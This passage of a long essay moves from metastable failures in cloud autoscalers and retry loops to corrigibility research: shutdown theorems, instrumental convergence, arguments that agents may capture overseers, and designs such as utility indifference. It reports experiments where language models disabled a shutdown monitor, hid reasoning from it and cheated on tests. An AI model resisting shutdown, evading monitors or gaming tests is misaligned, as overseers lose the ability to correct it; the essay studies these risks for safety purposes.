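| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 | 33 | 5 |
| 5 | 65 | 5 |
| 6 | 129 | 5 |
| 7 | 150 | 5 |

When the controller includes the resources that replicas use while starting up, each new replica raises the average use that it was supposed to lower. The number of replicas nearly doubles on every pass and reaches the maximum a minute and a half after the first.

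The last column follows the current Kubernetes rule. When an autoscaler is about to add replicas, it counts those that are still starting as using nothing. On the second pass, average use is then 240 ÷ 5 = 48 per cent, which is close enough to the target for the autoscaler to stop. Similarly, when measurements are missing, Kubernetes assumes zero use if the autoscaler would add replicas and use equal to the target if it would remove them. Uncertainty therefore always makes the change smaller, whereas at AWS and Facebook it set off repairs. The protection depends on pods reporting accurately when they are ready, because if a pod reports too early, its start-up work can still count as demand.

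### Why overload outlasts its trigger

The autoscaler's mistake ended once the pods had started. At AWS and Facebook, the trouble continued after engineers had removed the original fault, as it did with AWS's lease manager in 2025. All three were metastable failures, a term that Bronson and colleagues introduced in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). Brooker (2021) quotes their view that the root cause is the loop that sustains the failure rather than its trigger, since many triggers can start the same loop. The trigger in the earlier AWS failure was a misdirected network change, but preventing that change would not have protected the cluster from another fault that isolated as many nodes.

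Operators often accept this risk for the sake of efficiency. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that handles 90 per cent of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database faces ten times what it can handle. The researchers searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, including the AWS outage of April 2011. The reports are often vague, so the researchers had to judge which failures qualified.

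A small imbalance is enough to trigger this mechanism. In a simulation from *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, a server can handle an average of 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. A client resends its request if it gets no answer within nine seconds, up to three times. Demand then rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, and the queue grows to about 100 requests. Ten minutes after demand returns to normal, the queue is still full and the server is doing almost no useful work.

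Repeated requests keep the server busy, as they did in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' simulation. The server handles 10 requests a second, so a queue of 90 takes nine seconds to clear, and a request that joins behind it times out at about the moment the server reaches it. If every attempt times out, each request is sent four times, and 9.5 new requests a second become 38. Without retries, the queue would shrink by half a request a second, and a queue of 100 would clear in about 200 seconds. The simulated system recovered quickly when the researchers cut new demand to 8 requests a second.

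Retries do not always have this effect. In August 2026, maintenance on fibre-optic cables reduced network capacity in Google's Oregon region, and Google Cloud (2026) reported congestion, timeouts and a rise in retries. Engineers moved traffic away, restored the capacity and then returned the traffic in stages. The main services recovered in under two and a half hours, although some took longer to clear their backlogs. Capacity was reduced for most of the outage, so there is little sign that retries could have sustained the congestion on their own.

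#### Repairs that undo other repairs

Farahbakhsh and colleagues give a more general account that covers controllers as well as queues. They measure each component's distance from its own target, and assume that its own actions never increase that distance and that all the components could reach their targets at the same time. Under these assumptions, they prove that a metastable failure is possible only if the components form a cycle in which each one's actions can push the next further from its target or keep it from getting closer.

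The main example comes from a commercial gaming platform. A cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. If an active server stopped sending its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. One day several servers crashed, and the remaining servers became so busy that they failed to send their signals. The manager put them to sleep as well. Sleep took effect at once, but waking a server took longer, so even fewer servers were left to carry the load. The new servers were overloaded by the time they woke, and they also failed to send their signals. The number of active servers went up and down indefinitely, even after the crashed servers had recovered.

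The researchers designed a manager that gives the same commands but delays each sleep command until the replacements have had time to wake. The delay must be longer than the waking time plus the interval between checks. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager checks every 10, it must wait more than 70 seconds before putting the unresponsive server to sleep. They proved that this manager recovers from any temporary series of crashes, but only for a simplified model in which overload ends as soon as enough servers are active.

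In these terms, AWS had two problems. The first was a loop in which searches crashed nodes and the crashes caused more searches. Engineers broke this loop at 11:30 AM on the first day, and the cluster stopped deteriorating. The second was that the cluster had too little space for all the new copies. Changing the order or timing of the searches could not have created more space, so most of the stuck volumes had to wait for new servers.

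### Back-off, rate limits and capacity caps

The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because a client that tries again takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. Retries multiply when programs call one another in layers. If five layers each try three times, one customer's request can become 3⁵ = 243 database queries.

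Amazon's preferred remedy is back-off, which means waiting longer after each failure, usually twice as long as the previous wait. The next table applies back-off to one of the 100 units of data left without space in the storage example.

| Waiting rule | Retries in the first hour | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| One second each time | 3,600 | 1 second |
| Double each time, from one second | 11 | 34 minutes |
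| Double each time, up to one minute | 64 | 1 minute |

Back-off removes nearly all the useless searches but makes the controller slower to detect new space. With unlimited doubling, a node might leave data without its second copy for another 34 minutes after engineers had added servers. Limiting the wait shortens this delay, but the retries continue at a constant rate forever.

Back-off can also synchronize clients. If thousands fail at the same moment and follow the same rule, they all retry at the same moment too. Adding a random amount to each wait, known as jitter, spreads the retries out. Google lacked this protection during an outage in June 2025, according to a copy of its report on the status page of a customer, Ventrata. As the tasks of a service called Service Control restarted in Google's larger regions, they overloaded the database they all depended on. One region took up to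 two hours and 40 minutes to recover, while engineers limited how fast new tasks could start. Jitter also makes the source of an overload harder to trace, because the timing is random. For scheduled jobs, Amazon therefore gives each machine its own fixed delay, so that any problem recurs in the same pattern.

Rate limits restrict how many attempts a controller can make in a given time. Amazon's version gives each client a supply of tokens, and every retry uses one. When the supply runs out, the client can retry only at a fixed slow rate. The client can therefore retry immediately after a few isolated failures, but sends only a limited flow of retries during a long outage. A circuit breaker is stricter and stops all calls once errors pass a threshold. The Builders' Library warns that circuit breakers are difficult to test and can considerably delay recovery.

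A rate limit can hold back useful attempts along with useless ones. In April 2011 the limits that stopped the pointless searches also kept nodes from finding the new servers. Later in the same outage, the first limits on the backlog of control plane changes were too crude to let the right requests through, and engineers spent a night developing finer ones.

Controllers can also give up after a fixed number of attempts. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends a maximum number of retries or a maximum time, to avoid backlogs that lead to metastable failures. A limit is reasonable for a customer's request, because the customer will probably stop waiting anyway. It suits a storage controller less well, because operators install controllers largely for their persistence, and a node that gives up leaves data with too few copies until a person or another program intervenes.

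Capacity caps limit how much a controller can hold, however many attempts it makes. The autoscaler in the example stopped at 150 replicas only because of its cap, which would also block a 151st replica if the demand were real. Caps set separately for each service can add up to more than the cluster can hold unless someone checks the total. For example, ten services capped at 20 replicas each can request 200 pods in a cluster that has room for 100.

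Spare capacity makes shortages less likely, but operators pay for machines that usually stand idle, and one failure can still use up the reserve. In October 2026 a power failure shut down one zone of a Google region in Britain. Google Cloud (2026) reports that databases and other work moved automatically to the neighbouring zones and filled them. Some of these moves failed for lack of capacity, and so did some attempts to start replacement machines. Engineers decided whose work should wait by changing the capacity limits to favour customers who had reserved space.

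### Reacting to failure and planning for need

AI safety researchers worry about another route to heavy resource use, called instrumental resource acquisition. An agent gathers money, computing power or other resources because it predicts they will help it reach its goal. Many different goals could lead an agent to do this, since most are easier to reach with more resources.

The EBS nodes did not predict what they would need later. A node with a full set of copies had an error of zero and took no extra space, although a reserve would have helped it in the next fault. When the fault came, it searched for one kind of resource in one way. The AWS engineers did plan ahead. They brought in servers from elsewhere and then enlarged the reserve because they expected to need it in future failures. Enlarging the reserve was instrumental acquisition, but it was also a sensible precaution, so instrumental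 acquisition isn't harmful in itself.

A graph of storage use could look the same for a reactive controller and a planning agent until the error reaches zero. If engineers reconnect the old copies, a reactive controller stops searching for space at once, but a planning agent might keep the space it has gathered, or gather more, in case of another fault.

An agent with a bounded goal may still plan to acquire resources without limit. Suppose an agent must preserve a file for a year, and each copy has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in that time. With n copies, the chance of losing the file is 0.1ⁿ, which is 1 in 100 for two copies and 1 in 1,000 for three. Each extra copy reduces the risk without eliminating it, so if storage is free, an agent that maximises its chance of success always has a reason to make another. By contrast, a controller whose declared state is two copies stops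 adding copies once it has two.

Back-off would not slow this agent, because back-off takes effect only after a failure and all the agent's attempts succeed. A cap would stop it, as long as the agent could not raise the cap or find storage elsewhere. Charging for storage would also stop it in this example. If losing the file costs 1,000 and each copy costs 1, the third copy reduces the expected loss by 9 and is worth making. The fourth reduces it by only 0.9, which is less than the copy costs, so the agent stops at three.

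Autoscalers that forecast load fall between the two cases. They start replicas before demand arrives, but only by following a formula that a developer chose. An AI agent could both react and plan. If it requests more computing time whenever a job fails, it may only be retrying, as the EBS nodes were. Requests for extra capacity while its jobs are succeeding would be better evidence that it is planning ahead.

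## Corrigibility and the difference foresight makes

An agent that plans ahead can prepare for correction as well as for resource shortages. A replica controller undoes an engineer's change after detecting it, but an agent that expects the change could prevent the engineer from making it. Researchers who want to rule this out require much more of an agent than stopping when told.

### Four conditions for corrigibility

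Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four minimum conditions for corrigibility. A corrigible agent

1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off,
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them,
3. tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault,
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

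An ordinary controller has a mixed record on tolerating correction, since it accepts a changed declared state but reverses direct fixes.

The controller never deceives anyone, because it has no model of people or their beliefs. People can still draw false conclusions from its behaviour, for instance that a direct fix has worked, but Soares and colleagues' condition covers only attempts to mislead.

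A controller repairs a safety measure only if someone has included it in the declared state. If a monitoring program stops, Puppet restarts it only if the program is listed in its configuration. Otherwise, Puppet leaves the program off and reports nothing.

Preserving people's control can also fail, as when an engineer's change to one Argo CD application has no effect because ApplicationSet manages it.

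So controllers meet the condition on deception, which may be the hardest one for a capable agent, but fall short on others that a developer could often meet with a few lines of configuration. Soares and colleagues consider it straightforward to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. They think it becomes difficult when an agent can consider disabling its shutdown code, blocking the button, persuading the programmers not to press it, or building new agents without one.

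*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses a narrower standard. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent does not have to repair the button, let people modify its design, or build only corrigible successors.

A replica controller passes this test easily. So does Thornley's example, MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. Passing for this reason is poor evidence that a more capable agent with the same goal would pass, because that agent might know about the shutdown button and be able to reach it.

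### Reversal, escalation and prevention

Resistance to correction comes in three grades, which require different abilities.

| Grade | What the system does | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Undoes a correction after it happens | A target and a measurement | Argo CD restores the version in Git |
| Escalation | Pushes harder the longer a correction lasts | A memory of past errors | A heater raises its output while an air conditioner cools the room |
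| Prevention | Acts beforehand so that a correction fails or never comes | A prediction of the correction | An agent disables its off switch before anyone uses it |

The heater would increase its output in the same way in response to an open window, and the output stops growing once the error is zero, though this escalation can look like determination.

An agent with foresight can prevent a change while the error is still zero. Suppose an engineer's calendar shows that the declared number of replicas, r, will change from five to three tomorrow. The entry changes nothing that a replica controller reads today, so the controller cannot respond to it. An agent that reads the calendar could withdraw the engineer's access tonight.

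We can test for foresight by keeping the system's present state fixed and varying only the evidence that a correction is coming. If its behaviour changes, the system is responding to a prediction. The test also distinguishes foresight from accidental interference. For example, a deployment controller that enforces a list of permitted network addresses might remove the address an engineer needs to log in, but it would do so whether or not a correction was due.

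The test can miss prevention that an agent acquired in training. For example, some agents learned to disable their off switch under Langlois and Everitt's evolutionary method. Such a policy need not contain any forecast, because interruptions had already occurred during training and selection had discarded the policies that lost reward to them. The agent might disable the switch even on a day when nobody planned to use it. Prevention therefore requires either foresight or a training history in which interruptions reduced reward.

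### When prevention pays

Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being corrected at 2. It expects a correction with probability 0.5 and can prevent it, but doing so lowers its payoff by 1.

- If it does nothing, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.
- If it prevents the correction, it gets 10 − 1 = 9.

Prevention gains 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3. In general, an agent that maximises expected value has an incentive to prevent a correction when

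p(V − V_c) > c

Here p is the probability of correction, V is the value of finishing uncorrected, V_c is the value of being corrected, and c is the value given up to prevent correction. If prevention lowers the probability of correction without eliminating it, p in the formula becomes the size of the reduction. An attempt that cut the probability from 0.5 to 0.25 would gain 0.25 × 8 − 1 = 1.

The agent can have this incentive without any fear of being switched off or hostility to the people in charge. The incentive disappears if prevention itself lowers the agent's reward by more than 4, or if the agent thinks a correction is less than 12.5 per cent likely.

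A simple controller has none of the terms in this condition. It does not forecast corrections, so it has no p. It measures how far the system is from its target now, and assigns no value to a future in which it finishes or one in which someone corrects it, so it has no V or V_c. It does not compare the costs of different actions, because its rule determines what to do. The error, r − x, cannot replace V − V_c, because it is often zero when an agent would be deciding whether to prevent a correction.

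Soares and colleagues proved a version of this result. Their agent receives one score for its work if nobody presses the shutdown button and another for shutting down if somebody does. The agent will use resources to keep people from pressing the button if the score for shutting down is too low, and to make them press it if that score is too high. In the second case, it might even deliberately cause harm to convince its programmers to shut it down.

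In the example, the agent gains by preventing correction when it values being corrected at less than 8. If it can also guarantee a correction at a loss of 1, it gains by doing so when it values being corrected at more than 12. Between 8 and 12, it has no reason to interfere either way. This safe range shrinks to the single value 10 as the loss from interfering approaches zero.

### Instrumental convergence

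An agent has a reason to prevent correction only if V is greater than V_c. The argument from instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed in 2008 and 2012, is meant to show that this is true for most goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets it out in three steps:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would be more likely to achieve its goal if it preserved itself.
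2. Agents with such goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) illustrates this with a chess program whose only purpose is to win. The program has a reason not to be switched off during a game, even though it does not value its own existence. Soares and colleagues apply the same reasoning to changes of goal. An agent does better by its present goal if it keeps pursuing that goal. Learning that its programmers intended a different goal would not alter this, because the agent would judge the proposed change by the goal it already has.

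The first step is true even of a replica controller, since three copies of a service are more likely to stay up if the controller keeps running. The second step does not follow, because the controller doesn't choose actions by their effect on its chances of success. For an agent that does choose this way, the argument supports V > V_c but doesn't determine p or c. A chess program has little reason to resist interruption if it expects none or has no way to prevent it.

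Chin also connects the argument to persistence. An agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for a long project, so designers want one that works around obstacles. But such an agent might treat a person's intervention as another obstacle.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that the convergence is weaker than its supporters suppose. Gallow found that agents with randomly selected desires tend to preserve those desires and to favour choices that leave more options open, but concluded that "we should not give better than even odds" to such an agent promoting its own survival. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies that no assumption about random goals is necessary. If a goal requires an agent to keep operating, an early shutdown by definition lowers the chance of achieving it. This is correct, but it leaves open how many goals require continued operation. An agent that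 can delegate its task, or start a process that finishes without it, may lose nothing by being shut down.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the argument to the goals that agents learn in training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) under which its training behaviour was the best possible. If one of these functions favours shutdown in some new situation, swapping the rewards for shutdown and for a state the agent can keep returning to produces another function that fits the training equally well. Under this second function, an agent that gives enough weight to later rewards will avoid shutdown. If there are many such states, functions that favour shutdown are a small minority.

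Thorstad rejects the assumption that all the functions are equally likely, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. The objection is persuasive, but it doesn't show that agents always generalise correctly. Clark cites experiments in which trained agents kept their abilities in a new environment but pursued the wrong goal.

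### Thornley's theorems

Thornley's First Theorem makes the link between preferences and resistance exact. It concerns a moment when an agent can influence its shutdown button at no cost. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects someone to press it with probability g. Trying to prevent the pressing lowers this to f, and trying to cause it raises it to h. The choice affects nothing else. The theorem has six premises:

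- **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else it could choose.
- **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose or receive at the next step after each action, and judges its present actions by these predictions.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent may care whether someone presses the button, but not whether it has itself tried to interfere.
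- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If the agent is indifferent between two outcomes, moving probability from one to the other makes a gamble neither better nor worse.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

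Under these premises, an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will reliably try to get the outcome it prefers, by either causing or preventing the press.

The two indifference premises imply that the agent values staying on equally whether or not it interfered, and likewise for shutting down. The three actions therefore differ only in how likely they make each outcome. If the agent prefers to stay on, Better Chances makes prevention the best gamble. Transitivity links the comparisons, and Backward Induction turns the ranking of gambles into a ranking of actions. Option Set Independence keeps the ranking the same whichever options are available.

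With the values from the earlier example, let g be 0.5, f be 0.1 and h be 0.9. Preventing the button press is then worth 9.2, leaving the button alone 6, and causing the press 2.8. The theorem does not depend on these numbers. Because interference carries no penalty, even the slightest preference determines the agent's choice.

The theorem does not apply to a simple controller, because the controller does not satisfy Backward Induction. Infrastructure controllers are useful even though they don't think ahead, because their developers did so when they wrote the rules. Thornley, by contrast, finds it hard to see how an agent could be useful if it did not think even one step ahead. Relying on the developer's foresight works for tasks that can largely be specified in advance, such as maintaining three replicas, but much less well for open-ended work.

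#### Why useful agents tend to have a preference

An agent indifferent to shutdown would have no reason to interfere with it, but indifference is hard to maintain. Thornley's Second Theorem adds Completeness, the premise that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, an agent that prefers discovering more facts to fewer might be indifferent between discovering three facts in a short life and three in a long one. It must then prefer four facts in a long life to three in a short one.

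Each life can contain zero to five facts, so there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between the two lives in at most six of these pairs, so in at least 30 it has a preference about how long it lives. One design proposal therefore drops Completeness.

The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to prevent a shutdown. Suppose the same agent is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the next step to 50 facts now, and sees no value in an extra step in which it discovers nothing. It will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will give up more. But an agent needs some patience to be useful, a trade-off Perez points out in discussing how the law should treat AI agents.

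### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad considers how these arguments are used in debates about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. People who doubt that AI poses such a risk often suggest that someone could switch off a dangerous system. To answer them, the arguments would have to show that it is difficult to build a competent agent that accepts shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe, not just that some agents sometimes resist shutdown. Thorstad argues that they do not show this without substantial further assumptions.

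#### Mixed goals

An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on can serve one goal and conflict with another, so the convergence argument gives no prediction until someone specifies the goals and their weights. In the incentive condition, respect for people's wishes would add a further cost, m, to preventing a correction:

p(V − V_c) > c + m

With the original numbers, any m above 3 is enough to make the agent leave the correction alone.

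The best reply, from Thornley's discussion of training agents to dislike interfering with the button, is that the dislike may be too weak or too narrow. If the agent finds an opportunity that makes finishing worth 100, the left side of the condition rises to 49, and an m of 3 is no longer enough to deter it. And an agent that has learned not to block the button might still mislead the people who would press it, or build a decoy button.

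Thorstad answers that special training is necessary only if agents would otherwise resist urgent requests and cause catastrophes, and whether they would is the point in dispute. Neither side has measured m, and much of their disagreement is over who has the burden of proof. Thornley wants assurance that m is always large enough, while Thorstad wants evidence that it is dangerously small.

Caring about people is also different from respecting their control. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist programmers who tried to stop it from drugging people. So a goal that includes human welfare need not make m large.

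#### Conditional preferences

Thorstad's second objection starts with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to, because its preference changes once the request comes. Thornley's setting contains no request, so Thorstad adds one and argues that it could change an agent's choice in two ways.

First, a request for correction is evidence that continuing may be harmful. Suppose that after an urgent warning the agent sees a 30 per cent chance that continuing will lead to a result worth −20. The value of continuing falls to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, which is less than the 2 it would get from being corrected, so it no longer has a reason to resist.

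Second, the agent may care about obeying. It then violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because it prefers a history in which it complied with a request to one in which it did not.

An agent could obey every shutdown request it receives and still arrange to receive fewer, just as a dog that always drops food when told to might first carry it out of earshot. Thorstad's own definition of the problem rules out preventing requests, so this kind of obedience is only a partial solution unless it extends to requests that people would have made if the agent had not interfered.

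The argument from evidence is stronger here, because an agent that expects useful warnings has a reason to keep hearing them. According to Clark, this reason can fail if the agent is overconfident or thinks people's decisions are too irrational to be informative. An agent with another source of the same information may also disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Thorstad also drops Thornley's requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, because an agent that is about to do great harm should encourage people to stop it. This seems right for an agent that wants to be shut down because of the harm, but it doesn't resolve Soares and colleagues' worry that an agent might do harm in order to be shut down.

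#### The step to catastrophe

Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad thinks this difficulty falls far short of showing that an agent would cause an existential catastrophe after emphatic warnings. He gives the example of a dog that is not perfectly obedient either, but "will not eat me". A catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals an agent might have, so the agent has a reason to avoid one.

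One reply is that an agent could cause a catastrophe without expecting to. Reddit's autoscaler terminated healthy servers because it read outdated records. A capable agent with similarly bad information might place a high value on continuing and dismiss a warning as mistaken. This argument shows how such a case could arise, but not how likely it is.

Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats the convergence argument or Thornley's theorems as sufficient evidence of existential risk. It matters less for everyday operations, where even an hour's delay can cause serious losses. Thorstad expects even critics of the catastrophe argument to accept that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.

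### Human override as a cost

Clark's *The Veto Variable* argues that people's power to override an agent is a cost for almost any goal the agent might have. If people intervene with probability v and an intervention costs the agent an expected loss of L, the agent's expected success falls by

d = vL

In the earlier example, v is 0.5, L is 8 and d is 4, so the agent expects 6 instead of 10. The discount d is equal to p(V − V_c).

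Clark's claim has three main conditions. The goal must require the agent to keep operating for some time. The goal must not be one that by definition requires people to continue to exist and do well. And the agent must treat both its goal and its own competence as settled, so that it sees no corrective value in an override. With these conditions, Clark calls the claim "nearly analytic", or close to true by definition.

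The claim applies to almost any goal, but only if the agent is settled. Clark accepts that an agent that expects to make mistakes, and expects people to catch some of them, has a reason to value their interventions even if it is certain of its goal. Clark also conjectures that current training tends to produce settled agents, but acknowledges that present evidence counts against this.

#### Benevolent goals and captured overseers

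Clark's more original argument concerns agents with benevolent goals. An agent that seeks human welfare cannot achieve its goal by destroying humanity, but it might serve that goal better if its overseers intervened less. It could "capture" them, by which Clark means weakening their information, options or ability to coordinate.

A goal of this kind may do little to discourage capture, because there are so few overseers. Clark estimates that about 20,000 people work in leading AI laboratories and their regulators, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare equally, harm to the overseers alone can reduce the total by at most about 2.5 parts in a million. That loss would deter the agent only if it expected to gain less than that from capture.

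The calculation is simple, but it depends on a particular theory of welfare. It fails if losing control over AI harms everyone the AI governs, if the goal gives extra weight to the worst off, or if the goal forbids manipulation outright. Clark accepts all these exceptions, which include most philosophical accounts that value people's autonomy. Clark cares about the remaining cases because training objectives tend to contain only what developers can measure. The claim that deployed agents have goals of the relevant form is an extrapolation, as Clark says.

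#### Whether resistance pays

A positive discount does not mean resisting is worthwhile, because an attempt to escape oversight can fail, and it can provoke an intervention that would not otherwise have happened. Clark compares four responses: complying, becoming indispensable, influencing the overseers and removing them.

Suppose an attempt costs 1. It succeeds with probability 0.6, which removes the whole discount of 4. With probability 0.3 it provokes an intervention that costs the agent 8, where it would otherwise have expected to lose 4. Otherwise nothing changes. The expected gain is

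0.6 × 4 − 1 − 0.3 × (8 − 4) = 0.2

When prevention was certain to succeed, the agent gained 3 from it. If the chance of provoking an intervention rises to 0.4, the gain becomes −0.2, and the agent does better by complying. Better detection can therefore remove the incentive to resist without changing the agent's goal. This holds only for a single attempt, because an agent might first weaken the detection system and try again later.

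Clark also tested whether AI models could derive the argument themselves. Clark gave eight models from different developers an abstract description of an agent with a settled goal and a standing human override that has no corrective value, and asked what follows from it. In the main experiment, 76 of 79 answers concluded that the override lowers the agent's expected success, and 60 concluded that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. Six of the eight models derived the full argument in most of their answers.

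In an earlier trial, three models had stopped short of the conclusion about incentives because the description put the override outside the agent's control. The revised description distinguished people's ability to intervene, which the agent could not change, from how likely they were to do so. The results suggest that the conclusion follows fairly naturally from the premises, but they are not evidence of how the models would treat their own overseers. The models were also given the disputed premise that correction has no value as an assumption, and a single AI model scored all the answers.

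Clark counts people as one of several risks to an agent's success, along with hardware failure and competing agents. But an agent with foresight can influence people in ways that it cannot influence hardware. It can make them less likely to intervene by misleading them or by earning their trust through good conduct they can see. Unlike capture, trust leaves people informed and able to intervene. If good conduct lowered the chance of intervention in the example to 5 per cent, the discount would be only 0.4, so an attempt to escape oversight that used up 1 unit of value would lose the agent more than it gained.

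## Design proposals for agents that accept correction

In the previous section's example, an agent valued finishing its task at V = 10 and being corrected at V_c = 2. It had an incentive to prevent a correction whenever p(V − V_c) exceeded c, the value it lost by doing so. Most designs for agents that accept correction change one of these terms or how the agent uses them. Some resemble things engineers already do with infrastructure controllers. The papers proposing these designs don't discuss controllers, so the comparisons are inferences from how the mechanisms work.

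### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy it at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI that planned to betray people would take control of the detonator first. If it didn't care whether it exploded, taking the detonator would only complicate its plan. Armstrong therefore proposed adjusting the AI's utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, so that explosion and survival have the same expected value. The adjustment works without any further knowledge of what the AI wants.

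Soares and colleagues applied this to a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives its normal score, U_N. If someone does, it receives a score for shutting down, U_S, plus a correction term:

f = E[U_N | nobody presses] − E[U_S | someone presses]

E stands for the expected value, given the agent's chosen action. In the earlier example, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so a shutdown is also worth 2 + 8 = 10. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any value, however little, to make a press more or less likely.

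The agent also won't give up project value to keep its shutdown working. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery. Software that obeys shutdown commands takes slightly longer to write, which lowers the project's value from 10 to 9.9. If someone presses the shutdown button, machinery with this software halts safely, for a shutdown score of 2. Without that software, the machinery keeps running, for a score of −100.

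| Software | Value if nobody presses | Shutdown score | Correction f | Value if someone presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys shutdown commands | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores them | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The correction term compensates the agent in full for the runaway machinery, so it chooses the software that ignores the commands.

The agent may also have an incentive to press its own shutdown button. Suppose it will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | nobody presses] rises to 10. The correction term then makes the tails case worth 10 as well, so the agent values a commitment to shut down on tails as much as it would value preventing tails.

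An ignored field is the closest equivalent to indifference in a controller. When engineers tell Argo CD to ignore a replica count, it stops reverting other programs' changes to the count, including mistaken ones. An indifferent agent has the same weakness, because it neither competes for control of the button nor maintains it. Ignoring a field is safer in one respect, because the controller calculates nothing from the ignored count, whereas the agent's correction term depends on when people press the button, and the arm exploits this.

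*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later version called causal indifference. The agent plans both for a world where a shutdown order comes and for one where it doesn't, and treats their relative probability as something it can't influence. It therefore prepares to obey and avoids building machinery that can't stop. But it has no particular reason to keep people well informed. In one of the paper's examples, both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate their operator because this increases their reward, and the operator may then fail to order a shutdown that he or she would otherwise have wanted.

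### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also arranges for correction to cost the agent nothing, but starts by giving it the power to refuse. If an agent can refuse any correction for free, it has no reason to spend effort preventing one. Hudson then rewards each action according to how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused all corrections, whether or not it does refuse them. A small bonus, δ, goes to agents that accept:

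reward = Q(action, refusing) + δ if the agent accepts

Q is the predicted long-run value under the original goal. The agent receives the reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and optimizes only its current reward.

In Hudson's example, an agent walks to a target across a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. The agent can take a detour past a button that disables these requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, shutdown is worth 2, the detour subtracts 1, the tile triggers a request half the time, and δ is 0.1.

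| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight and accept requests | 6 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, then refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, then accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, banning refusal alone would make the detour the agent's best choice. After the transformation, its best choice is to go straight to the target and accept any request on the way.

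The coin trick should fail against this design, because the agent's reward is calculated as if it refuses the shutdown the arm triggers, and tails would still bring it nothing. The problem with the machinery remains, because a shutdown function has no value in a calculation that assumes refusal. Hudson therefore offers an extended version, in which the penalty for creating other agents that resist correction is larger than anything the agent could gain by creating them. This requires a list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson doesn't provide a complete one.

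The main theorem covers every goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. Until someone first requests a correction, the transformed agent serves the original goal just as well as an untransformed agent with that goal.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models could pass their coding tasks only by cheating, and they had information that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. With the ordinary goal of passing the tests, models that also had information on how to disable the monitor did so 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1 per cent. Attempts to disguise their reasoning from the monitor also fell, from about 17 per cent to almost none. The transformation made the models accept oversight but did not reduce cheating, which still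 occurred in about 92 per cent of cases.

The design does not prevent actions that block corrections with no downside for the agent, so developers have to give every such action at least a slight downside. An agent can also block a correction by accident, or do serious damage before anyone requests one. In a trained agent, Q is a learned prediction and may be wrong.

No controller needs this transformation, because it removes an incentive to act before a correction comes, and a simple controller never has that incentive.

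### Uncertainty about the objective

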